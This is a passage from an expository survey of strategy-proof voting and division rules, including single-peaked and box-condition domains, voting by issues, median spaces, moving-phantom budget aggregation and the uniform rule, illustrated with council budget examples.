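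Shigehiro Serizawa proved a similar theorem in 1995 for schemes in which everyone has some influence on every question. His condition was necessary but not sufficient, because it mainly restricted comparisons among the outcomes that are possible after a truthful report. Barberà and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here for a library budget of 10, 20, 30 or 40. Two councillors, Asha and Bruno, report their peaks, and the budget is the median of those peaks and a phantom at 30. Asha's peak is 10, and Bruno ranks the levels 40, 10, 20, 30. If Bruno is truthful, the outcome is 30, his last choice. If he reports 10, the outcome is 10, his second choice. Serizawa's condition allows Bruno's ranking, because only 30 and 40 are possible when he reports 40. The later theorem excludes it by also requiring 30 to rank above 10 and 20.

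In *Single-peakedness and strategy-proofness of generalized median voter schemes*, Berga (2002) studies continuous amounts and again finds that the largest suitable domain for a given scheme is a variation of single-peakedness. The theorem for grids is stronger, but neither result implies the other.

### Lowest and highest peaks together

A few simple rules can together require the whole box condition even if each requires only part of it. On a line, strategy-proofness of the lowest-peak rule restricts how voters rank the levels below their peak, and strategy-proofness of the highest-peak rule restricts how they rank the levels above it. If both rules are strategy-proof on a minimally rich domain, every preference in the domain is single-peaked.

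Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, prove this for any tree, meaning a network with exactly one path between any two points. For each end point of the tree, they define an *extreme rule*, which takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the reported peaks and chooses the point in it nearest to that end point. On a line, the two extreme rules choose the lowest and the highest peak. On a minimally rich domain, all the extreme rules are strategy-proof exactly when every preference is single-peaked on the tree. Without minimal richness, the theorem still holds for the alternatives that are the peak of some preference in the domain, provided there are at least three.

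The same argument works on a grid if we choose either the lowest-peak or the highest-peak rule separately for each coordinate. With two budgets, this gives four rules. Suppose a voter with peak p ranks z above y, although y is in the box between p and z. In each coordinate, use the highest-peak rule if z_k is at least p_k, and the lowest-peak rule otherwise. If everyone else has the peak y, the voter gets y by reporting p truthfully and z by reporting z. The four rules are therefore all strategy-proof only if every preference meets the box condition.

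### Domains that admit at least one good rule

A council may not care which rule it uses, as long as it has a good one. According to Barberà, Faruk Gul, who co-wrote the 1993 article on schemes, conjectured that good strategy-proof rules exist only where preferences are single-peaked in some sense.

The box condition is not necessary without further assumptions, because strategy-proofness is easier to achieve when voters have few preferences to report. *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness* (Chatterji and Massó, 2018) gives five rankings of four alternatives for which a unanimous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule exists. Three different alternatives come last in these rankings, so the rankings are not single-peaked on any line. Theorems in this area therefore assume that the domain is rich enough, but the definition of "rich enough" varies between them.

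Chatterji and Massó derive a structure on the alternatives from a voting rule. They assume that the rule is strategy-proof, tops-only, anonymous and unanimous, and that the number of voters is even, which lets them treat each half of the electorate as one voter. One alternative prevails over another if it is the outcome when one half has the first as its peak and the other half has the second. Their richness condition depends on the rule. If y prevails over x, and z is not between them in the order of prevailing, some permitted ranking with peak x must place y above z, and some permitted ranking with peak y must place x above z. Under these assumptions, prevailing is a partial order, and the outcome for any two peaks is the lowest alternative in this order that is at or above both.

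One example on a grid is the coordinatewise median of two voters' peaks and a fixed phantom vector α. Under this rule, y prevails over x when y is in the box between x and α. A voter must like y at least as much as z whenever y is in both the box between the peak and z and the box between the peak and α. This is much weaker than the box condition. For instance, a voter whose peak is α may rank the other vectors in any order.

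So a single good rule can exist without the box condition, even under all of Chatterji and Massó's assumptions. They also show that the preferences suitable for every α are exactly those that meet the box condition. The argument is the same as for the median of three voters, with the phantom at y replacing one of the colleagues.

Their theorem allows ties and infinitely many alternatives, and does not assume that the alternatives form a grid. In 1998, Bogomolnaia had found conditions under which a two-voter rule on a finite set amounts to a coordinatewise median on some grid. With three voters and somewhat stronger conditions, the preferences must also be multidimensional single-peaked on that grid.

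### Random rules that allow compromise

Chatterji and Zeng obtained the full box condition in 2017 by studying rules that choose a lottery over the alternatives. They call such a rule strategy-proof if, for every k, no lie gives a voter a better chance of getting one of their k favourite alternatives than telling the truth does.

The simplest example is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and chooses that voter's peak. This is strategy-proof for any preferences. A *generalized random dictatorship* draws a list of voters, one for each coordinate and possibly with repeats, and the voter drawn for a coordinate sets it. Chatterji and Zeng prove that, on a minimally rich domain, all generalized random dictatorships are strategy-proof exactly when every preference is top-separable.

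To see why top-separability is needed, write each outcome as (library budget, roads budget), and suppose Asha's favourite library budget is 30 but she prefers (10, 50) to (30, 50). Everyone else has the peak (10, 50). If the draw lets Asha set the library budget and somebody else set the roads budget, her truthful report leads to (30, 50). If she reported (10, 50) instead, the outcome would be (10, 50) for certain.

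These rules may give zero probability to obvious compromises. Suppose half the council has the peak (10, 30), the other half has the peak (30, 30), and everyone's second choice is (20, 30). No draw can produce (20, 30), because nobody has a library peak of 20. Chatterji and Zeng's *compromise property* excludes such rules. It requires that there be a fixed division of the voters into two groups, as equal in size as possible, such that whenever everyone within each group has the same ranking, and the two groups' rankings have different peaks but the same second choice, that second choice has a positive probability.

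Their richness condition requires that voters' rankings can change gradually without leaving the domain. Each step either swaps two vectors that are next to each other in a ranking or, if the ranking is separable, swaps two values of a coordinate on every slice at once. For example, a step of the second kind could move 20 ahead of 10 for the library, whatever the roads budget. Any step that changes the peak must be of the second kind. If two rankings with different peaks both place v above w, some route between them must keep v above w throughout. If two rankings have the same peak, some route between them must keep that peak, and if their peaks are on the same slice, some route must keep the peak on that slice.

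A minimally rich domain of this kind admits a unanimous, strategy-proof random rule with the compromise property if and only if it is multidimensional single-peaked. Chatterji and Zeng derive the order of each coordinate's values rather than assuming it, and in general it is a tree. If the domain also includes two rankings that are exact opposites, each tree is a line, and multidimensional single-peakedness is the box condition on a grid.

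The proof that the condition is necessary first shows that the rule must be tops-only. Two values of a coordinate count as neighbours if one swap on every slice can change the peak from one to the other. Suppose 20 is a neighbour of both 10 and 30. Then a ranking with peak (10, 30) and a ranking with peak (30, 30) can both have (20, 30) second. By the compromise property, the rule gives (20, 30) a positive probability for these rankings, and since it is tops-only, it does so for all rankings with these two peaks. A voter with peak (10, 30) who preferred (30, 30) to (20, 30) could get (30, 30) for certain by reporting it as the peak, so the voter must prefer (20, 30).

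The same argument applies to longer chains. The chains cannot close into a loop, because two neighbouring values in the loop would also be the ends of a longer chain. Being neighbours, they would leave no probability for any other value, which contradicts the positive probabilities of the values between them on the longer chain. The values therefore form a tree, which is the same on every slice, and all separable rankings in the domain meet the box condition on these trees.

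The richness condition extends this to rankings that are not separable. Suppose such a ranking places z above y, although y is in the box between its peak and z. Then there is a route from it to a ranking with peak z that keeps z above y throughout. The peak must change somewhere on this route, and the ranking just before the first change is separable. But a separable ranking in the domain must place y above z, a contradiction.

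For the converse, Chatterji and Zeng construct a suitable rule on every multidimensional single-peaked domain. The rule draws a vector a at random, with a positive probability for every vector. On a grid, it then chooses, in each coordinate k, the value nearest to a_k in the range from the lowest to the highest reported peak. This is Moulin's median with all the phantoms at a_k, so it is strategy-proof. If two groups have different peaks and the same second choice, that second choice is in the box between the peaks, so the rule chooses it whenever it is drawn.

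Chatterji and Zeng also give a version for rules without lotteries, which replaces the compromise property with anonymity. If a domain meets the same richness condition and admits a unanimous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule for some even number of voters, it is multidimensional single-peaked. Conversely, every multidimensional single-peaked domain admits such a rule for any number of voters. Anonymity is not enough for random rules, because a random dictatorship that gives all voters the same chance is anonymous.

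### How much the richness condition contributes

The box condition combines top-separability with single-peakedness on every slice. Chatterji and Zeng's richness condition implies top-separability without reference to a voting rule. The same argument about routes proves this, because a route that preserved a violation of top-separability would have to pass through a separable ranking.

With yes/no decisions, top-separability and the box condition are the same, so top-separable preferences meet the box condition whether or not a good rule exists. The claim that a good rule requires the box condition therefore adds nothing in that case. When a coordinate has three or more values, the theorem is stronger, because the existence of a good rule implies that preferences are single-peaked on each slice.

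An example from the same article shows what can happen when the richness condition fails. A town decides whether to build a clinic, a bridge and a school. Suppose two residents may have any of the 384 rankings that meet the box condition, or this one:

nothing, school, clinic, clinic and school, bridge, bridge and school, all three, clinic and bridge.

A resident with this ranking wants the school only if the town builds both the clinic and the bridge, which violates top-separability. A unanimous and strategy-proof random rule with the compromise property still exists for these 385 rankings. It mixes two generalized dictatorships with six of the eight rules that choose the point nearest to a fixed vector, leaving out the rules for "clinic and bridge" and "all three". A resident who truthfully reports "nothing" as their peak then never gets the clinic and bridge without the school, so their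 preference for adding the school in that case never matters.

Single-peakedness is not necessary for good voting rules on a line either. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, describe weaker conditions that still allow strategy-proof, anonymous and tops-only rules. Given a fixed threshold on the line, a preference only has to fall from the peak to the threshold and rank everything beyond the threshold below the threshold itself. It can rank the alternatives on the other side of the peak in any order. Within the class of domains they study, full single-peakedness becomes necessary if *every* strategy-proof rule must also be tops-only. Their 2017 richness condition for grids also guarantees that every strategy-proof rule is tops-only.

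Gul's conjecture is therefore better supported for single-peakedness in a broad sense than for the box condition. A council needs the full condition if it wants to use the median or to choose freely among several rules. If it just wants some good rule to exist, the box condition is necessary only under strong assumptions about which preferences voters may have.

### Deciding each coordinate without the box condition

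Le Breton and Sen proved in 1999 that if voters may have any separable preference and each coordinate has at least three values, the only unanimous and strategy-proof rules are generalized dictatorships. Separability lets the council decide each coordinate separately, but it allows every ranking of a coordinate's values, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to each coordinate. Chatterji and Zeng show that allowing lotteries adds only generalized random dictatorships.

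The median is not strategy-proof here. Suppose one resident prefers a small library to a large one and a large one to a medium one, while two others have peaks at medium and large. The median is medium, the first resident's last choice, but by reporting "large" that resident can change it to large. With yes/no decisions there is no middle value to rank last, so majority voting on each decision remains strategy-proof.

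The hybrid preferences from Chatterji and Zeng's 2023 railway example allow partial compromise. They are top-separable but need not be single-peaked within a marked stretch of a coordinate. For the first facility, that stretch covers every available site except station 2.

If voters may have all the hybrid preferences for given stretches, every strategy-proof, unanimous rule combines a separate rule for each coordinate. In a coordinate without a stretch, any unanimous scheme works. In a coordinate with one, some voter must be a dictator whenever all the peaks are in the stretch, although others may have influence outside it. For instance, the town could put the first facility at Carol's favourite station, except that it goes at station 4 if she wants station 2 and neither Asha nor Bruno does. Asha and Bruno can together bring the facility as far as the edge of the city, but Carol decides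 where in the city it goes.

Chatterji and Zeng call a domain *decomposable* if its strategy-proof, unanimous rules are exactly the combinations of strategy-proof, unanimous rules for the separate coordinates. They prove that a rich domain is decomposable if and only if it is a hybrid domain. A council can therefore decide each budget separately without giving anyone a reason to lie, even if preferences do not meet the box condition.

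Their richness condition is weaker here than in 2017 in one important respect: a change of peak no longer has to go through separable rankings. Even the domain of all possible rankings is rich in this sense, so richness alone does not imply top-separability. Top-separability instead follows from decomposability, because every generalized dictatorship on a decomposable domain must be strategy-proof.

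This also gives a second way to derive the box condition. Suppose a rich domain is decomposable and admits an anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rule. Decomposability makes the domain hybrid. Anonymity excludes a dictator on any stretch, so no coordinate can have such a stretch, and every preference must meet the box condition.

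## Betweenness when not every combination is available

Suppose a town can afford a clinic or a bridge but not both. Write each option as a vector with the clinic first, using 1 for building a project and 0 for not building it. The vector (1, 1) is infeasible, which leaves (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Now take a resident with the ranking

(1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0).

This ranking meets the box condition on the full grid of four vectors. Without (1, 1), the resident's best option is (0, 1), the bridge alone, and the rest of the ranking is not single-peaked around it because (0, 0) is in the box between (0, 1) and (1, 0) but the resident ranks it last.

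### Favourites that the town cannot afford

A resident whose peak is infeasible may gain by voting for something other than their best feasible option. Barberà and colleagues give an example in their 2005 article. The town builds a project only if all three residents vote for it, and it cannot build both the bridge and the clinic. Two residents want the bridge alone. The third ranks the options in the order both, clinic, bridge, nothing, and so votes for the clinic. The town builds nothing. If the third resident had voted for the bridge, the town would have built it, which this resident prefers to nothing.

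Changing the number of votes required does not help. Suppose residents add up the values they place on the projects. Someone who values the clinic at 2 and the bridge at 1 ranks the clinic first, the bridge second and building nothing third, and other values produce the other five possible rankings of these feasible options. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies, and any strategy-proof rule that can choose each of the three options is a dictatorship.

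Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997), in *Voting under constraints*, avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's overall favourite is feasible. A resident who wants the clinic then cannot also want the bridge, and so prefers nothing to the bridge. Four of the six rankings remain, exactly those that are single-peaked on the line clinic, nothing, bridge, so the median rule works again. With three residents, it builds a project if two of them want it.

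The assumption has a drawback, which the same three economists acknowledge in a 2005 article. People often want more than they can have, but the assumption makes the preferences they may hold depend on what is feasible. For yes/no decisions, the article drops the assumption and divides the projects into *sections*, the smallest groups that the town can decide on without regard to the other projects. Suppose the town can also build a school, whatever it does about the clinic and the bridge. The clinic and bridge form one section, with three possible choices, and the school forms another, with two.

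If residents can have any additive preferences, a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator for every section with more than two possible choices. Different sections can have different dictators, and residents can vote on a section with two choices. For example, Asha could choose among the clinic, the bridge and neither, while everyone votes on the school.

This arrangement fails if preferences only have to be separable. In an earlier example, a resident preferred the bridge alone to the clinic alone, but the clinic and school to the bridge and school. If Asha has this ranking, her best feasible package is the clinic and school, so she asks for the clinic. If the others vote against the school, she gets the clinic alone and would have done better to ask for the bridge. Barberà and colleagues prove that, with separable preferences and at least three possible outcomes, a strategy-proof rule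 must let one voter decide everything, unless the constraints only settle some projects in advance and leave every combination of the others available. Without constraints, the same rules are strategy-proof for additive and separable preferences.

### Betweenness from shared properties

Nehring and Puppe start from the feasible alternatives instead of deleting vectors from a grid. They describe each alternative by its properties, such as "costs at most 20 thousand pounds" or "includes a bridge". Each property must hold for at least one alternative, the negation of each property must also be a property, and any two alternatives must differ in at least one property. A property and its negation together form an *issue*. An alternative y is between x and z when y has every property that x and z share.

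| Alternatives | Properties | What is between x and z |
|---|---|---|
| Levels on a line | "At most v" and "more than v", for each level v | The levels from x to z |
| Vectors on a grid | The same, for each coordinate | The box |
| Yes/no vectors | "Includes project k" and "does not include project k" | The vectors that agree with x and z wherever those two agree |
| Places on a road network without loops | For each road, which side of it the place is on | The places on the route from x to z |
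| Any unrelated alternatives | "Is a" and "is not a", for each alternative a | Only x and z themselves |

For y to be between x and z on the grid, it must spend at most 40 on roads if both of them do, and more than 10 if both of them do. Properties like these confine each coordinate of y to the range between x and z, which gives the box. In the last row, x and z share the property "is not y" for any third alternative y, so y is not between them. Since nothing is strictly between two alternatives, every ranking is single-peaked. This is the setting of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

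Nehring and Puppe also work out which betweenness relations come from a list of properties. They are the ones that meet five conditions:

- x and z are both between x and z.
- If y is between x and z, it is also between z and x.
- If two alternatives are between x and z, so is everything between those two.
- If y is between x and z, and z is between x and y, then y and z are the same.
- If y is not between x and z, some division of the alternatives into two groups puts x and z in one group and y in the other, and each group contains everything between any two of its members.

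Shortest paths in a network do not always meet these conditions. Suppose two railway junctions each have a direct line to the same three villages. Both junctions are on shortest paths from the first village to the third, and the second village is on a shortest path between the junctions. But the second village is not on a shortest path from the first to the third, so the relation breaks the third condition.

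When some vectors on a grid are infeasible, the remaining ones keep their properties. A vector y is between x and z if y is feasible and each of its coordinates lies between the corresponding coordinates of x and z, inclusive. For the town that cannot afford both projects, building nothing is therefore between building only the clinic and building only the bridge, so the three options form a line in the order clinic, nothing, bridge.

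Single-peakedness is defined as on a grid, with this betweenness in place of the box. Nehring and Puppe show that a preference is single-peaked exactly when properties can be divided into good and bad ones so that three conditions hold. First, the negation of a good property is always bad. Second, an alternative ranks above another if it has all the other's good properties and at least one more. Third, some alternative, the peak, has all the good properties. For a resident who wants both projects, "includes a clinic" and "includes a bridge" are both good, but no feasible option has both. The resident's preference therefore fails only the third condition, that the peak is feasible.

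### Voting by issues

Under voting by issues, a voter supports a property if their peak has it. Each property has a family of winning coalitions, and a coalition is winning for a property exactly when the remaining voters are not winning for its negation. The outcome is the alternative that has every property whose supporters form a winning coalition, if there is one.

If such a combination always exists, the rule is strategy-proof for the same reason as on a grid. Switching from a lie to the truth can only add support for the properties of the voter's peak, so the truthful outcome is between the peak and the outcome of the lie.

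Nehring and Puppe prove the converse for domains that meet two richness conditions. First, if nothing is strictly between x and y, some permitted ranking must put x first and y second. Second, if y is not between x and z, some permitted ranking with peak x must put z above y. On such a domain, every onto, strategy-proof rule is voting by issues. This result extends the theorem for grids to any property space.

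But the properties that win a majority may contradict one another. Suppose three voters each have a different favourite among three unrelated alternatives a, b and c. The properties "is not a", "is not b" and "is not c" each win by two votes to one, and no alternative has all three.

A *critical family* is a set of properties that no alternative has all of, but if any one property is dropped, some alternative has all the rest. "At most 20" and "more than 30" form a critical family on a line, and the three properties in the last example form another. The *Intersection Property* requires that whenever we choose one winning coalition for each property in a critical family, the chosen coalitions all share at least one member.

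Voting by issues always produces an outcome exactly when it meets this condition. Suppose that winning coalitions chosen for a critical family, one for each property, have no common member. Each voter can then have a peak with all the family's properties except one whose coalition does not include that voter, because dropping any property from a critical family removes the contradiction. Everyone in each coalition supports its property, so all the properties win, although they contradict one another. Conversely, if the winning properties contradict one another, they contain a critical family, and the supporters of each property in it form a winning coalition. These coalitions have no common member, because no voter's peak can have all the contradictory properties.

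### When the town must build something

Suppose a town has a grant for a clinic, a bridge and a school, and must build at least one of them. Every yes/no vector except (0, 0, 0) is then feasible. If three residents have the peaks (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), simple majority rejects every project and so gives no feasible outcome. Without the constraint, the same peaks led to (0, 0, 0), which everyone might want to change.

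Apart from each property and its negation, the only critical family is "no clinic", "no bridge" and "no school". If the rule treats n voters alike, each property H has a quota m_H, the number of supporters it needs. The quotas of a property and its negation add up to n + 1, and the Intersection Property becomes an inequality for each critical family:

sum of (n − m_H) over the properties in the family < n.

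With three residents and simple majority, each quota is 2 and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is not below 3. If one vote is enough to build the clinic, all three residents must oppose it to reject it, and the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is below 3.

Counting votes shows why the inequality is right. A project that needs *a* votes can receive at most *a* − 1 and still fail. Everyone wants at least one project, so the three projects receive at least *n* votes in total, and they cannot all fail if the three values of *a* − 1 add up to less than *n*. For three residents, the three quotas can therefore add up to at most 5, which is true of 10 of the 27 possible combinations.

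If the town also treats the projects alike, the quota for building must be about a third. With 101 residents, a project must go ahead if 34 people want it, and rejecting one takes 68 votes. More generally, Nehring and Puppe show that whenever a critical family has three or more members, an anonymous rule must require a supermajority of at least two thirds for at least one property.

The constraint also limits how well a town can protect the status quo. With all eight vectors available, the town could let any 40 per cent of residents preserve the current arrangement, whatever it is, by requiring more than 60 per cent for every change. Suppose instead that (0, 0, 0) is excluded and the town has only a clinic. If 38 per cent want the clinic alone, 31 per cent the bridge alone and 31 per cent the school alone, this rule would close the clinic and add neither of the other projects, which gives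 the excluded vector. The town can still protect its current arrangement against a minority, for example by requiring a simple majority to add a project and unanimity to close the clinic. The clinic alone then wins whenever 51 per cent have it as their peak.

### Median spaces

The three peaks in the example have no median, meaning that no available alternative is between each pair of them. With (0, 0, 0) excluded, the only other vector between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0), which is not between either of them and (0, 0, 1). A *median space* is a set of alternatives in which any three have a median. Lines, trees, grids and full sets of yes/no vectors are all median spaces.

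Nehring and Puppe prove that a space is a median space if and only if every critical family has exactly two members. Constraints on yes/no decisions therefore leave a median space, however many there are, if each links only two properties, as "not both the clinic and the bridge" and "no bridge without an access road" do. "At most two of the three projects" links three properties at once, so it does not leave a median space. A town that can afford only one of three projects has an easier problem than a town that can afford two, because its limit consists of three pairwise constraints. But the smaller budget makes it less plausible that every voter's favourite combination is affordable.

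With two budgets, almost any reasonable constraint is harmless. Nehring and Puppe note that a connected set of grid points forms a median space if no row or column has a gap. The grid points of any convex region meet this condition if they are connected. One example is the set of all combinations of the two budgets that stay within a cap on total spending.

A rule is *neutral* if it treats all alternatives alike. Nehring and Puppe require this only when the voters have at most two different rankings among them. Relabelling the alternatives in those rankings must relabel the outcome in the same way. Under voting by issues, neutrality means that the same coalitions win for every property. Their main theorem on median spaces is that, with three or more voters on a rich domain, a neutral, non-dictatorial, onto and strategy-proof rule exists exactly when the alternatives form a median space. If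 the rule must also be anonymous, it has to be majority voting on every issue, and the number of voters must be odd.

As in the argument about inefficient outcomes with three projects, we can divide the voters into three groups, any two of which form a winning coalition. No voter belongs to all three of these coalitions, so a critical family with three or more properties would violate the Intersection Property. If every critical family has two properties, the Intersection Property only requires that any two winning coalitions overlap. They do, because the voters outside a winning coalition never form a winning coalition themselves.

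On median spaces, single-peaked preferences are exactly those that are convex and separable. Convexity here means that if y lies on a unique shortest path from x to z and a person prefers x to y, they must also prefer y to z. Separability means that they rank any two pairs of neighbouring alternatives that differ in the same property the same way. Convexity alone is enough on a tree, and separability alone is enough for yes/no vectors.

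Elsewhere, the equivalence between single-peakedness and convexity can fail. Suppose a resident has a single-peaked preference over six villages on a ring road around a lake. All the other villages lie on shortest paths from the resident's favourite to the village opposite it, so the resident ranks the opposite village last. But the opposite village is also on the only shortest path between its two neighbours, and the resident ranks it below both, so the preference is not convex.

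Savaglio and Vannucci use medians to describe the strategy-proof rules on some of these spaces, the distributive lattices, which may be infinite. Examples include grids and the sets of projects that satisfy requirements such as "no bridge without an access road". A voting rule based on reported peaks is strategy-proof on such a lattice exactly when we can build it by taking medians repeatedly, starting from the voters' peaks and some fixed alternatives. This holds for both of the paper's versions of single-peakedness, the box condition and the compromise version.

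### Caps on total spending

Barberà and colleagues (1998) let amounts vary continuously and allow the feasible set almost any shape. The set must be closed and bounded, with no parts of lower dimension than the space around it, such as a line attached to a solid region. They still assume that peaks are feasible, although they describe this as a limitation. Under these conditions, every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is a generalized median voter scheme whose coalitions satisfy the earlier version of the Intersection Property from the 1997 article.

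Choosing the amount for each item separately can produce an outcome that isn't available. Suppose three councillors can spend at most 80 thousand pounds on the library and roads together, and they choose the median peak for the library and the highest peak for roads. If their peaks for the library and roads, in thousands of pounds, are (50, 20), (40, 20) and (20, 50), the outcome is (40, 50), which costs 90 thousand.

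The earlier Intersection Property is a condition on every infeasible vector y and every finite list of feasible vectors. In each coordinate, we choose one coalition that can stop the outcome from falling below y and one that can stop it from rising above y. For each z on the list, we then pool the members of the first coalition in every coordinate where z is lower than y and of the second in every coordinate where z is higher. The property requires that, whatever coalitions we choose, some voter belongs to the pool for every z on the list.

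In the example, let y be (40, 50) and take the feasible vectors (20, 50) and (40, 20). The first two councillors can stop the library budget from falling below 40, and the third can stop the roads budget from falling below 50. No councillor belongs to both collections, so the rule fails the test.

A scheme with this property never chooses an infeasible vector. Suppose it chose an infeasible y. In each coordinate, the voters with peaks at or above y would form a coalition able to stop the outcome from falling below y, and those with peaks at or below y would form a second coalition able to stop it from rising above y. Now take the voters' peaks as the list. In any coordinate where a voter's peak is below y, that voter is not in the first coalition, and where it is above y, the voter is not in the second. So no voter is in the collection for their own peak, and therefore no voter is in all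 the collections, which contradicts the property.

Nehring and Puppe consider their own version more transparent because it requires checking only the critical families and, for anonymous rules, reduces to inequalities.

For a spending cap, a quota rule has an equally simple condition. Suppose there are m budgets and n voters, and raising any budget above any level takes Q votes. Then at least Q voters have a peak at or above the outcome in each budget, so at most n − Q have a lower one. If m(n − Q) is less than n, at least one voter's peak is at or above the outcome in every budget. That peak respects the cap, so the outcome does too. The condition is the same as

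mQ > (m − 1)n.

Barberà and colleagues show that it is also necessary. With two budgets, a simple majority is enough when n is odd. When there are at least as many budgets as councillors, as with three of each, every increase requires unanimity.

Less uniform rules give voters more scope. With the cap of 80 thousand pounds, the council could use any scheme for amounts up to 40 for each budget, and require unanimity to exceed 40 for either. If the library budget exceeds 40, every councillor's library peak is at least that high. At least one councillor has a roads peak at or above the chosen roads budget. That councillor's two peaks total at most 80, so the chosen budgets do too.

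Barberà and colleagues describe a rule for irregular feasible sets in the plane. One voter decides everything inside a certain box, and the outcome leaves the box only if everyone agrees. They do not recommend this rule, but it shows that strategy-proofness does not force a full dictatorship even on an irregular set, as long as such a box exists and peaks are feasible.

### Dividing a fixed sum

A council that must spend exactly 30 thousand pounds on the library, roads and parks has a harder problem. The possible divisions lie on a flat triangle in three-dimensional space, which has no volume, so the 1998 theorem does not apply. The natural preferences are also different. Nehring and Puppe assume that everyone wants more of everything, with additive utility and diminishing returns to each good. A councillor's peak is then the best affordable division, and it changes with the sum available.

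Suppose the council divides the money in steps of 10 thousand. For these preferences, y is between x and z when, for each of the three goods, the amount in y is between the amounts in x and z. This is coordinatewise betweenness again, but it now also applies to the last good, whose amount is whatever remains after the other two.

Nehring and Puppe prove that only dictatorships are both onto and strategy-proof here. Their argument uses voters' option sets. Every onto, strategy-proof rule is tops-only, so voters with the same peak must choose the same option from a given option set. The set must therefore contain, for each possible peak, one option between the peak and every other option in the set. Nehring and Puppe call such sets *gated*. On a grid, every box is gated.

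Suppose Asha can obtain the divisions (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10) but not her favourite, (10, 10, 10). Both available divisions overspend on the library, one by taking money from parks and the other by taking it from roads. Among people with Asha's peak, some mind losing the park money more and others mind losing the roads money more, so they would choose differently. Asha's option set must therefore contain (10, 10, 10) if it contains the other two divisions.

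Any two neighbouring divisions have a common neighbour to which the same argument applies. Since a gated set has no gaps, an option set with more than one division contains two neighbours, and repeating the argument shows that it contains all ten divisions. Given the others' reports, each voter can therefore bring about either any division or only one. Nehring and Puppe show more generally that a rule must be dictatorial whenever the only gated sets are single alternatives and the whole set.

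If the council could leave money unspent and each councillor wanted a definite amount for each of two budgets, the coordinatewise median would respect any cap. But these councillors always prefer to spend leftover money on something else, so the best library budget depends on how much they spend on roads.

### Phantoms that move

The impossibility result holds only if people with the same peak can rank other divisions differently. If everyone judges a division by its city-block distance from their peak, two councillors with the same peak have the same preferences, and Asha is indifferent between (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10). Non-dictatorial rules then exist.

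Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, start from two simple methods that fail. The mean of the reported divisions always adds up to 1 but, as on a line, gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Taking the median share for each project gives them less reason to lie, but the medians may not add up to 1. If three voters each want to give everything to a different project, all three medians are 0.

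Freeman and colleagues repair the median by moving the phantom voters. A *moving-phantom mechanism* has n + 1 phantoms for n voters, placed identically for every project. All the phantoms start at 0 and move continuously up to 1, never backwards and never overtaking one another. At each moment t, project j has the provisional share

median of (f₀(t), …, fₙ(t), p₁ⱼ, …, pₙⱼ),

where the f's are the positions of the phantoms and the p's are the voters' proposed shares for the project. The mechanism stops when the provisional shares add up to 1.

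A voter cannot gain by lying, even though a lie can change where the phantoms stop. The effect of a lie can be split into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where they were. The rule for each project is then an ordinary median, so the project's share either stays the same or moves farther from the voter's favourite share. If the shares move by L in total, the division becomes worse for the voter by exactly L, measured in city-block distance, and the sum of the shares changes by at most L. In the second step, the phantoms move to restore the sum to 1. This pushes all the shares in the same direction, so their total movement equals the change in the sum, which is at most L. The second step can therefore at most cancel the voter's loss from the first.

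This proof assumes that a misallocated pound is equally bad whichever project it affects. A councillor who cares more about parks than roads may accept a small loss on roads in the first step for a gain on parks in the second. The positive result therefore depends on an assumption about preferences that few participants in the Israeli polls consistently satisfied.

Different movements of the phantoms favour different goals. In the *independent markets* mechanism, the phantoms are evenly spaced between 0 and a value x that increases until the shares add up to 1. With three voters who each want everything for a different project, the phantoms are at 0, x/3, 2x/3 and x. Each project has a median of x/3, so x stops at 1 and each project gets a third. Similarly, if 6 of 10 voters want to give everything to one project, 3 to another and 1 to a third, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Freeman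 and colleagues call this property *proportionality*. The same division is the only equilibrium of a game in which voters receive one credit per project and spend as much of each as they like, and the budget is divided in proportion to the spending.

Another movement sends the phantoms from 0 to 1 one at a time. It chooses a division with the smallest total distance from the voters' peaks, and it is the only efficient moving-phantom mechanism. But it heavily favours majorities. If 100 voters want everything for one project and 99 want everything for another, the first project gets the whole budget. So no moving-phantom mechanism is both efficient and proportional. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Brandt and colleagues proved the same year that this holds for all strategy-proof mechanisms under city-block preferences. *Discrete Budget Aggregation*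 (2025) adds that efficiency, proportionality and strategy-proofness are compatible under a different model of preferences.

For two projects, the moving-phantom mechanisms cover all the anonymous, neutral, continuous and strategy-proof rules. De Berg and colleagues prove that for three or more projects there are others. One such rule first gives each project the highest share that any voter proposed for it, up to a common ceiling chosen so that the shares add up to 1. If a project's share then exceeds a fixed threshold, which is at least half the budget, the rule cuts it to the threshold and divides the excess equally among the other projects. This rule is not unanimous, because it cuts a share above the threshold even when all the voters agree on it.

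Rules outside the moving-phantom class are no fairer in the worst case. De Berg and colleagues measure fairness by the city-block distance from the mean of the proposals, the outcome if each voter allocated an equal share of the budget. With m projects, every anonymous, neutral, continuous and strategy-proof mechanism is at least (m − 1)/m from the mean for some proposals. For three projects the bound is 2/3, which means a third of the money goes to different projects than under the mean. A moving-phantom mechanism called the ladder never exceeds this bound.

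## Dividing several goods among people with single-peaked preferences

When people divide goods, each person gets their own bundle and may care only about that bundle, whereas a vote gives everyone the same outcome. Suppose three people run a café and must share 12 hours a week at the till and 12 hours in the kitchen. They earn an hourly wage, and each has an ideal number of hours for each job. Every hour must be covered, so they can't leave unwanted hours unassigned.

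A bundle is a vector whose first coordinate is the number of till hours. The box condition now applies to each person's ranking of their own bundles, with their ideal bundle as the peak. A division rule takes any list of reported preferences and chooses bundles that add up to the available hours.

### One good

At the till, Asha's ideal is 2 hours, Bruno's is 5 and Carol's is 8. These add up to 15 hours, but only 12 are available. The *uniform rule* gives everyone their ideal amount or a common cap, whichever is smaller, and sets the cap so that the shares use up all the hours. Here the cap is 5, so Asha gets 2 hours and Bruno and Carol get 5 each.

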